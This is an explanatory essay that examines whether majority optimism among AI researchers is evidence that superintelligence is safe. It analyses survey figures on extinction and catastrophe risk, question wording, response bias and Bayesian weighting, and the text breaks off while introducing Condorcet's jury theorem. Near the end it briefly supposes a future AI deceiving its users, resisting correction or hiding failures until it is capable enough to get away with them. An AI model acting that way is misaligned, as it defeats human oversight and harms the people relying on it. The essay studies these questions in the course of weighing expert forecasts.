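# Does Expert Optimism Show That Superintelligence Is Safe? How to Weigh Majority and Minority Forecasts

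## The argument from expert optimism and what it would have to show

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers disagree about what would happen if someone built it. In the largest surveys, most think a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. A minority forecasts catastrophe, up to human extinction, and a few people consider that nearly certain. Most people who need a view, including legislators and voters, cannot check the technical reasoning on either side, so they can only decide how much weight to give the experts' beliefs.

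One common answer treats the optimism of the majority as a reason for calm. Written out, it runs:

1. Most experts expect superintelligence to go well.
2. Experts are usually right about their own field.
3. So superintelligence is probably safe.

People have made this argument in print. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published an article denying that experts see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. Its subtitle called these experts "the people who should really know". Taylor (2023), reporting for Fortune on an open letter from AI experts, quoted a comment that the letter "shows the tech community doesn't believe it ends with the nightmare scenario".

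Etzioni's argument runs into trouble at step 1. As Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Etzioni asked respondents when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. When 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", he called that beyond the foreseeable horizon and inferred that they saw no threat. Yet Russell, who had long warned of the risk, had chosen that answer himself. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier surveyed the hundred most cited AI researchers about outcomes, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Etzioni answered that claims about AI risk should rest on data. That is fair, but his own data covered only arrival dates, so they cannot settle whether superintelligence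 would be harmful.

### Three claims that pass for one

Even if the survey asked the right question, "safe" in the conclusion could mean at least three things: that good outcomes are more likely than bad ones, that the chance of catastrophe is small, or that building the system is acceptably safe. A government deciding whether to allow a project needs to know whether building the system is acceptably safe, but surveys of optimism mostly address whether good outcomes are more likely than bad ones.

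The best-known survey question shows how an expert can be optimistic overall and still see a substantial risk of catastrophe. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is close to superintelligence but not identical to it. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. A hypothetical respondent might answer 25% extremely good, 35% on balance good, 15% neutral, 13% on balance bad and 12% extremely bad. This person is a net optimist, meaning someone who gives good outcomes a higher total probability than bad ones (here 60% to 25%), but also thinks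 there is roughly a one in eight chance of something like extinction.

Real respondents combine hope and worry in much the same way. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers. In the poll, 48.5% expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity and 29.1% expected a bad one. Yet nearly 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The sample is small and "plausible" is a loose word, so the poll is weak evidence of how large the risk is. It does show that researchers' optimism about AI's long-term effect is a poor guide to whether they find a major risk plausible.

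People who doubt that AI will take over or kill everyone can also worry about its other dangers. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks an AI takeover is far-fetched, but he said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that centralized control of AI is "the biggest danger". Someone could think AI will probably leave most people worse off but almost certainly won't kill them. A survey would count that person as a pessimist, even though they worry about extinction as little as anyone.

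LeCun also supplies the best version of the optimist's case, which doesn't rest on a majority of experts. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he compares AI to the printing press, which helped people with bad intentions as well as everyone else but was overwhelmingly worth having. He grants that for people who believe the risks are existential, the trade-off "is not a trade-off", but replies that this belief is a big jump to make. His confidence that AI is worth building therefore depends on a prior judgement that the catastrophic risk is negligible. An optimist who put that risk at 10% could not use his argument to reach the same conclusion. The conclusion would be especially hard to defend to a public that expects AI to meet the safety standards of aviation, as Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*.

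### A hundred optimistic engineers

Suppose a hundred engineers inspect a bridge, and each reports a 90% chance that it will hold. All hundred expect it to hold, so a count of opinions would show unanimous optimism. Yet if their estimates are right, the bridge has a 10% chance of collapse.

Counting optimists is misleading because it ignores the size of each estimate. An engineer counts as an optimist with any estimate of safety above 50%. All hundred would be optimists if they each said 51%, which implies a 49% risk, or if they each said 99.9999%, which implies a risk of one in a million. Unanimous optimism is therefore compatible with any risk from zero to just under 50%.

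If a hundred engineers report that a bridge is safe after reading the same drawings, the hundredth report adds very little to the first. Their agreement could justify more confidence than any one of them expressed only if they had tested different parts of the bridge or brought different evidence.

Counting optimists can even make the riskier of two bridges look safer. Suppose that, for another bridge, ninety engineers give a 99.9% chance of holding and ten give 49%. This bridge has ninety optimists instead of a hundred, but the average estimate of the risk is about 5%, half that of the unanimous panel, and the median estimate is 0.1%.

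Those last two figures are the mean and the median. The mean is the average, which a few high answers can raise a lot. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and it doesn't change however extreme the highest and lowest answers become. The gap between them is large in the AI surveys. For one question about extinction, put to 1,321 researchers in 2023, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A writer can use the same set of answers to reassure readers by quoting the median or to frighten them by quoting the mean.

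The often-repeated figure of 68% is the share of researchers who think good outcomes are more likely than bad. It does not measure how likely they think bad outcomes are. In September 2026, the commentator Richard Hanania wrote about what a non-expert should do with such surveys. He observed that one can usually trust an expert consensus but that this field does not have one: in a more recent survey, a quarter of researchers put the risk of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. He is right that researchers disagree about the size of the risk, but the same figures show broad agreement that humanity will probably come through. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 25% both expect survival, even though their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 25.

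### What the numbers are numbers of

"Catastrophe" needs a definition before anyone can put a probability on it. The surveys mostly ask about human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. A Swedish newspaper poll of 50 researchers and experts, which Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* (2026) summarises, used almost exactly this wording and added a deadline of 2050. People who cite such surveys tend to leave out the loss of control. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would end in disaster, told TVW that the median surveyed researcher sees something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all", but the survey question was broader than that. Someone who expects humans to live on as powerless dependants of machines would give a high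 probability in the survey and a low one if asked about Scher's version.

The probabilities are subjective, meaning that each is a measure of one person's confidence. An insurer, by contrast, estimates a driver's accident risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this difference to argue against the AI figures in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that they reposted in October 2026. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to a record of similar events or by deriving it from a trusted model, as astronomers partly can for asteroid impacts. Extinction by AI has neither a comparable set of past cases nor a settled theory, so its probabilities rest on personal judgement and "carry no authority by themselves". An outsider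 who sees only a percentage has no reasoning to check. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in one of the surveys and came to regret it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it asked about extinction without naming any mechanism.

Narayanan and Kapoor direct this objection at people who cite high risk estimates to justify restrictions, but it applies equally to low estimates. If nobody has grounds for putting the risk at 10%, nobody has grounds for putting it at 0.1% either, so "most experts think it will be fine" is no better as evidence than "experts see a one in ten chance of doom". Their objection implies that surveys of experts can't settle whether superintelligence is dangerous.

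Anyone who uses the surveys is deferring to experts, which means adopting an expert's opinion because the expert holds it, without judging the reasons oneself. People reasonably defer to pharmacists and structural engineers every day, and mostly do well by it. Step 2 of the argument claims that deference also works for forecasts about superintelligence, which depends on who the experts are and how they acquired their knowledge.

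### Who the experts are

At least four groups could be called experts on this question. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work and how fast they have improved, and they make up most of the survey samples. Safety researchers study how AI systems go wrong and how people might keep control of them. Forecasters, especially "superforecasters", have a measured record of unusual accuracy on questions that resolved within months or a few years. Risk specialists study how large disasters happen, whether from pathogens, nuclear war or newer causes.

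These are different skills, and each group lacks some that the others have. Grace and colleagues say their respondents are experts in AI research, not in AI forecasting. The critic Gary Marcus, whose view Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* (2026) endorses, makes the related complaint that most alarmed insiders at the AI companies know very little about the fields from which they imagine the fatal event coming. For example, a language-model engineer who fears an engineered virus is a layman in virology.

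The label "expert" can also be applied broadly. In one much-quoted comparison, 73% of "AI experts" believed that AI will benefit jobs, against 23% of American adults. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* gives the definition used: people living in the United States whose work or research relates to AI and who had been authors or presenters at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024. That is a reasonable way to find people who work with AI, but it also selects people who chose AI as a career. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), lists the over-representation of optimists among the possible biases of expert surveys. The bias could also run the other way, since safety research may well attract people who were already worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters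 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) avoids some of this problem by reporting AI experts, superforecasters and the public separately.

No one, including anyone in these four groups, has seen what happens after a superintelligence arrives. Structural engineers, by contrast, deserve deference because their profession has learned from many bridges that stood and some that fell. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that he also said, in the same interview, that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Both remarks can be sincere. Expertise in building AI is still relevant, since it helps in judging what systems can do and how they fail. But it has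 not been tested on this outcome, and "experts are usually right about their field" is a generalisation from cases where expertise has been tested.

### The same mistake in reverse

All of this applies equally to expert alarm. The parallel argument is that an expert is frightened and experts know their field, so superintelligence must be dangerous. This argument was widely made in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September, saying that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) objected that the coverage barely examined where these claims came from and assumed that, since these people make the technology, "surely they know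 best".

The objection is valid but limited. Coxon gave up a job to speak, which is some evidence of sincerity, but sincere people often misjudge risks. The lower bound of Hubinger's figure is the same as the bridge engineers' figure. Newspapers reported Hubinger's figure as a warning, but a survey that only tallied how many experts expect humanity to survive would have included a researcher who put the risk at just over 10%.

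Sorting experts by how respectable they look does not help either. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* (2026), criticises commentators who dismiss safety worries because many of the worriers belong to odd subcultures, but treat the calm of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as disinterested. An expert's motives and manners are weak evidence about AI. Other people can examine the mechanism or incident that an alarmed expert describes, or a calm expert's explanation of why the mechanism would not work.

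Expert opinion could still support a conclusion about safety, or about danger, if enough of the links held. The first step is to establish what the researchers were asked and what they answered. The next is to work out how much a majority should change anyone's belief, which depends on how much more likely that majority would be if superintelligence is safe than if it isn't. One then has to judge which group knows most about this question, find a defensible way to combine the groups' estimates, and decide how to treat the few people who are nearly certain of disaster. A probability can be compared with a standard of acceptable safety only after these steps. A practical difficulty would remain, because most of the people who fill in the surveys do not decide what gets built.

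## Finding out what the experts said

Most claims about what AI researchers believe trace back to one series of surveys. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run it four times since 2016 under the researcher Katja Grace. The familiar 68% comes from the October 2023 round, which was not published in a peer-reviewed journal until October 2025. It reflects opinion in 2023, and opinion in this field changes quickly. In 2022, researchers' combined forecast was an even chance that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible by 2060, and fourteen months later that date had moved to 2047.

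### The 2023 survey

Grace and colleagues collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading outlets for AI research (five conferences and a journal) and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. In the invitation, they described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. To keep the questionnaire short, they put most questions to a random subset of respondents.

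Nearly everyone gave probabilities for five possible long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, and 68% of them were net optimists. The median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

Among the net optimists, who made up 68% of respondents, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. So about a third of all respondents expected advanced AI to turn out well but also saw at least a 5% chance of something like extinction. Likewise, 59% of the net pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

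Each respondent also received one of three questions about an extinction-level outcome, meaning human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Of those asked how likely future AI advances are to cause such an outcome, 47% answered 10% or more. The share was 41% when the question included the words "within the next 100 years" and 51% when it covered only outcomes caused by human inability to control AI. On the five-way question, 38% had given extremely bad outcomes a probability of 10% or more. The range "38% to 51%" comes from these four wordings of roughly the same concern.

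Other answers from the same survey were partly reassuring and partly worrying. Of the respondents who received the question, 55% thought that people's concerns about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Yet 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. A slower pace of progress would make 35% most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% said the same of a faster pace.

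### The round published in September 2026

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 authors from the same six outlets and received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate. After removing people invited by mistake, the group analysed 1,580 replies. On the plain extinction question, the median estimate was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, up from 16.2%.

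Experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction doubled from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. The median jumped because people tend to answer in round numbers, so it can be 5% or 10% but is rarely in between. When the three extinction questions are pooled, about 46.5% of respondents gave 10% or more in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. The median became 10% once that share passed one half, so a shift of between four and five respondents in every hundred was enough to double it.

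This round is probably also the source of the quartiles that Hanania quoted in September 2026 from a "December 2024" survey. The fieldwork date and the median of 10% both match, and 26% of the AI Impacts respondents gave 25% or more, as about a quarter did in Hanania's chart. This is an inference from those matches, and a reader has to trust the chart for the lowest quartile, 1%. If it is right, the quartiles show what researchers thought nearly two years before the alarm of autumn 2026.

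The new round has another weakness. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the round think it under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the outlets where AI Impacts finds people to survey. This method is therefore becoming less able to reach the people who have seen the most advanced systems.

### The same experts on benefits and on catastrophe

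The best source for opinion from 2026 is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It puts regular rounds of questions, called waves, to AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and separately to superforecasters and the public.

In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, to 2046. It found that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public forecast a somewhat or very positive effect. The 57.5% is not an update of the 68%, because the two figures measure different things. In the same wave, experts forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as affordable AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.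 Their median date was 2050, assuming this happens this century. Many of those who expected a positive effect by 2046 may therefore have been picturing AI well short of superintelligence.

The ninth wave followed within weeks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. Today that would mean more than 800 million deaths. The forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause one in each of two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

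| Global catastrophe from AI by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Each column assumes its scenario, so a forecaster has to weight the two by their likelihood to get an overall figure. Someone who held both medians for 2100, thought the scenarios equally likely and ignored anything in between would put the risk at 6%. If the same person gave slow progress a 90% chance, the risk would be 2.8%. The rapid column comes closer to showing the risk if someone builds superintelligence. The slow column still includes some of that danger, since AI that progresses slowly until 2030 could become superhuman in 2060.

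The experts' written reasons help explain the gap. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. A low estimate from someone in that group depends on governments reacting in time. One reader of Hanania's essay similarly suggested that some forecasters may be calm because they expect regulation to prevent disaster. Citing their calm as a reason not to regulate would be circular.

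As in 2023, most of the experts expect AI to do good, but the median expert sees a substantial risk of catastrophe if progress is rapid.

### Why the figures differ

By late 2026, a newspaper could have cited three expert estimates of 10% as a consensus. The median respondent in the latest AI Impacts round gave 10%, and so did the median LEAP expert in the rapid scenario. The third estimate came from the MIT AI Risk Initiative. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years unless the world introduces more safeguards.

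The three numbers describe different events. The MIT group's threshold is more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so an expensive enough cyberattack would qualify without killing anyone. When the Forecasting Research Institute used a similarly low threshold (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from one AI-driven event), the median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050. The AI Impacts question has no deadline and includes permanent loss of human power even if nobody dies, which LEAP's definition does not. LEAP's definition covers an engineered plague that kills one person in ten and leaves the survivors to rebuild, which most people wouldn't call extinction or permanent disempowerment.

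The forecasts also have different conditions. The MIT figure is conditional on safeguards not improving, and LEAP's is conditional on rapid progress. The AI Impacts extinction questions are unconditional, so someone who thinks superintelligence would be extremely dangerous can still answer 3% because they think it is unlikely to arrive.

The wording of a question affects the answers even when the event is nearly the same. "Extremely bad" outcomes are a broader category than extinction-level ones, and the five-way question also assumes that high-level machine intelligence exists, so its figure should, if anything, be higher. In 2023 it was lower, with a mean of 9% against 16.2% on the plain extinction question. Disasters caused by loss of control are only some of the disasters AI could cause, so they can't be more probable than the whole set. Yet the median was 10% on the question about loss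 of control and 5% on the general version. Different people answered each version, and chance could explain part of the four-point gap in the share giving 10% or more. Still, respondents probably form an estimate when asked rather than report a settled one, and the phrasing affects the estimate.

The largest known wording effect comes from outside the AI Impacts series. In a study that accompanied a 2022 forecasting tournament, one group of college graduates gave probabilities of AI extinction in the usual way. Another group saw examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million. Nobody knows whether AI researchers' answers would shift as much. Grace and colleagues suggest that researchers' training in mathematics might make them less susceptible,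 and report a smaller wording effect in their own data. Respondents who estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to become 50% likely gave a combined forecast of 17 years, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed dates implied 34 years.

Researchers sound much calmer when they are asked about their worries rather than about probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed replies from 4,260 researchers surveyed in the summer of 2024. Of these, 87% thought AI's benefits equal or outweigh its risks, and only 9% thought the risks greater. Asked for the one thing about AI that worried them most, only 3% mentioned existential risk, fewer than mentioned malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%). The paper concludes that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology.

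That is good evidence of what researchers worry about, and it counts against describing the field as gripped by fear of extinction, but it is poor evidence of how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who is certain that AI will flood the internet with false information, and who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, could sensibly name misinformation as the top worry. The coding of the answers also matters a little, because O’Donovan and colleagues counted worries about "alignment and control", meaning whether AI shares human values and stays under human direction, as a separate 4%. Some of those worries overlap with what others call existential risk. The 87% includes people who think that benefits and risks are balanced, so it should not be compared directly with the 68%.

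O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey in which Bao and colleagues grouped 2,352 AI scientists by their views of both risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, saw high risks and high benefits, while 20.6% were simply positive. People in the first group would have to pick a side if a survey asked only whether they were optimistic.

Who answers a survey can matter more than anything else about it. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, polled before a summit on the subject, gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median is two and a half times that of the general AI researchers in the latest AI Impacts round, even though the AI Impacts question has no deadline. The field attracts people who are already worried, so a high figure was predictable, but that doesn't show whether it is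 right or wrong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a higher median still, in the 40% to 60% band, for the audience at a public event at Harvard, who answered an adapted version of the plain AI Impacts question before the event began. They had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, but self-selection may not explain the whole gap between their answer and the AI Impacts result, because the question had changed slightly and more than two years had passed.

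Small polls are imprecise. The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if the respondents were a random sample. For the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet's poll of 50 researchers and experts, it would be about fourteen. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the Cybernews respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% preferred slower progress. Support for slowing AI may well have grown in those three years, but we can't establish that from two differently worded questions and a sample of 103.

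### Is the main survey biased toward alarm?

One criticism of the AI Impacts surveys is that the questions and the organisation behind them lead respondents toward predicting disaster. Scientific American connects the survey to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as an existential threat comparable to nuclear weapons, and objects that merely asking for a probability of extinction favours that way of thinking. O'Donovan and colleagues add that Grace's team treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that a probability hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both have a strong interest in AI risk, paid for the 2023 round.

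The other criticism is that worried researchers are more likely to reply. A commenter called lilly made this case in the discussion under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). The commenter pointed out that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%, while this survey had 15%. Researchers who find the subject silly may never have opened the survey. A computer science professor had also told the commenter that the results did not match the level of concern among colleagues.

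The response rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the respondents are representative. Suppose that 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. They make up 6% of everyone invited, and the 85% who did not reply could hold any view, so the true share could in principle be anywhere from 6% to 91%. To narrow that range, we need to estimate how strongly concern about AI affects the decision to reply. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered this in the same discussion. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest, the true share would be 0.4 / (0.4 + 3 × 0.6), or about 18%. Christiano thought a factor of three implausibly large for a survey advertised as being about progress in AI. The largest differences in response rate between demographic groups were around a factor of 1.5. With a factor of that size, the true share would be roughly 30% if worried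 researchers were more likely to reply, or 50% if they were less likely to.

Grace's own reply, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, goes through the points at which bias could get in:

- **Before opening the survey.** The invitation did not mention risk. In 2022, Grace tried different combinations of logos and affiliations, including groups known for worrying about AI, and saw no clear difference in response.
- **On the first pages.** About 15% of those who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything. They could see only three pages before having to answer, and only the third mentions extinction.
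- **Partway through.** About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Even if the least worried 5% had dropped out, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction questions, the medians would still be 5%.
- **Among enthusiasts.** Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about them only a little or very little, the median for an extinction-level outcome was the same 5%.

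Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who had not, and women were 66% as common. Researchers in Asia replied somewhat less often than average. People with an undergraduate degree from Asia gave a median risk of 10%, compared with 5% for those with a degree from Europe or North America, so correcting for the lower response rate in Asia would slightly raise the estimated risk.

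The check on people who had barely thought about the subject is the strongest of these, because it excludes the activists whom critics suspect of driving the result. It doesn't address the opposite possibility, that dismissive researchers stayed away. The vague invitation makes this less likely, but each round has attracted a lot of publicity, so it must get harder to keep the topic a surprise. AI Impacts asked people why they declined the 2024 round, but only twelve answered, far too few to estimate anything from. Two of them mentioned not wanting to encourage what they expected such research to lead to.

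Other surveys give mixed evidence on whether Grace and colleagues' respondents were unusually gloomy. In a 2023 poll that they cite, 72% of 216 computer science professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI will end up, close to the 68% of net optimists in their own survey. But in a 2019 survey that they also cite, the median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%, compared with 5% in theirs. The 2019 survey polled researchers from two of the same conferences, used the same five outcomes and had a slightly better response rate of about 20%, so a critic could reasonably take 2% as the better figure for researchers of that period. Even a median of 2% is inconsistent with the view that no serious researcher sees a danger.

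The charge that the questions were loaded is harder to answer, but part of it is wrong. Tim van Erven complained that the survey asked about extinction without naming a mechanism. One of the three versions of the question does name a broad one, human inability to control AI, and it produced the highest estimates. Half of the respondents also answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. On funding, AI Impacts replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias if the goal were to please a funder with biased results.

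The more serious doubt is whether people who answer 5% are giving a real estimate. In the same discussion under Grace's post, Joshua Blake suggested that many people write 5% to mean "small chance, don't know", and he treated the median as an upper bound. Grace answers that someone who believes the risk is tiny would write 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as clumsy ways of writing one in a million. This is a convincing reply to the idea that nearly everyone means almost zero, but it is less convincing against Blake's reading, in which respondents have no estimate and choose a small, polite number. Christiano seems about right that most machine-learning researchers have not thought hard about the long-run effects of AI but intuitively find a range of bad outcomes plausible.

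Grace doesn't claim more precision than this. She says the survey is useful first for refuting the once common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which it does even if bias has inflated the figures by half. A government can't use it to determine whether the risk is 2% or 10%. The FAQ acknowledges that the forecasts are rough and that it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind.

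### Reading the next headline

The table shows what the main figures measure. Some percentages in the last column are shares of people and others are probabilities, and most misleading headlines about these surveys come from confusing the two.

| Source and date of answers | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers, 15% of those invited | Long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, assuming it exists | 68% of people were net optimists; median probability of extremely bad outcomes 5%, mean 9% |
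| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 1,321 of the same researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median probability 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts' fourth round, in Portfolio, December 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers, from a 10% response | The same question | Median probability 10%, mean 18.3% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, summer 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers, about 4% of those invited | Risks against benefits; greatest single worry | 87% of people saw benefits as greater or balanced; 3% named existential risk |
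| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Expert panel | Effect on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% of people expected a positive effect |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Expert panel | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median probability 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, in NDTV, reported autumn 2026 | More than 270 experts | A million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without more safeguards | Probability 10% |
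| Pre-summit poll, February 2026 | 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median probability 25%, mean 34% |
| Cybernews, in Sandle, autumn 2026 | 103 AI researchers | Whether to slow or stop the most advanced AI | More than half of people in favour |

For any new figure of this kind, it is worth finding the original question and asking:

1. Is the number a share of the respondents or a probability that they gave?
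2. What exactly would have to happen, and by when, for the forecast to come true?
3. Does the question assume that superhuman AI exists, or that safeguards stay as they are?
4. If the number is an average, is it the median or the mean?
5. Who received an invitation, how many of them replied, and did they know the topic beforehand?
6. In which month did they answer?

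## Working out how much a majority counts as evidence

Suppose the surveys are accurate and 68% of AI researchers are net optimists. How reassuring that is depends on how many of them would still be optimists if superintelligence were going to end in disaster. If most of them would be, their optimism is almost no evidence that superintelligence is safe.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 90% chance that most researchers would be optimistic if superintelligence would go well, and a 60% chance if it would go badly. An optimistic majority then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, for the claim that superintelligence would go well.

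Under Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the new odds are the old odds times this ratio. Someone who starts with a 20% chance of disaster has odds of 4 to 1 on a good outcome. Multiplying by 1.5 makes that 6 to 1, so the chance of disaster falls to one in seven, or about 14%. With a ratio of 1, it would stay at 20%, because experts who would be equally optimistic either way provide no information. With a ratio of 10, the odds would be 40 to 1, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 2.4%.

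| Chance of disaster before hearing the experts | After, if the ratio is 1 | If it is 1.5 | If it is 3 | If it is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 3.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 14% | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 25% | 9% |

### Would the experts have noticed?

Most of the argument is about how likely an optimistic majority of experts would be in a world heading for disaster. Even if a safe world were certain to produce such a majority, a 60% chance of one in the dangerous world would limit the ratio to 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. For the ratio to reach 10, the chance of an optimistic majority in the dangerous world could be at most 10%.

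One way to get a figure is to estimate the chance that the danger, if real, would be visible by now. Suppose there would be a 20% chance that most researchers stayed optimistic if they could see the danger, and a 90% chance if they couldn't, the same as in the safe world. Someone who thinks there is a 43% chance that the danger would be visible gets about 60% overall, and dividing 90% by 60% gives the ratio of 1.5. Certainty that it would be visible raises the ratio to 4.5, which takes a 20% chance of disaster down to about 5%. Someone certain that it wouldn't be visible gets a ratio of 1 and should ignore the survey.

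An optimist can make a decent case that researchers would see the danger. They work with these systems every day, so they would be among the first to notice one deceiving its users or resisting correction, and they want to stay alive as much as everyone else. A pessimist can answer that nobody has yet worked with a superintelligence, and that some of the failures people fear would appear only in a system capable enough to get away with them. Self-selection could also make the profession optimistic regardless of the actual risk, and few of the surveyed researchers had thought much about the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

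Optimism could even be more common in worlds that end badly, because optimistic developers may take fewer precautions. That would push the ratio below 1. The strength of this effect is hard to estimate, but it is a reason not to treat 1 as the worst case.

### A vote of 68 to 32

A ratio of 1.5 looks small when thousands of people have answered, and a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785 seems to justify a much larger one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a version in which a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above 50%, and whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the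 group grows.

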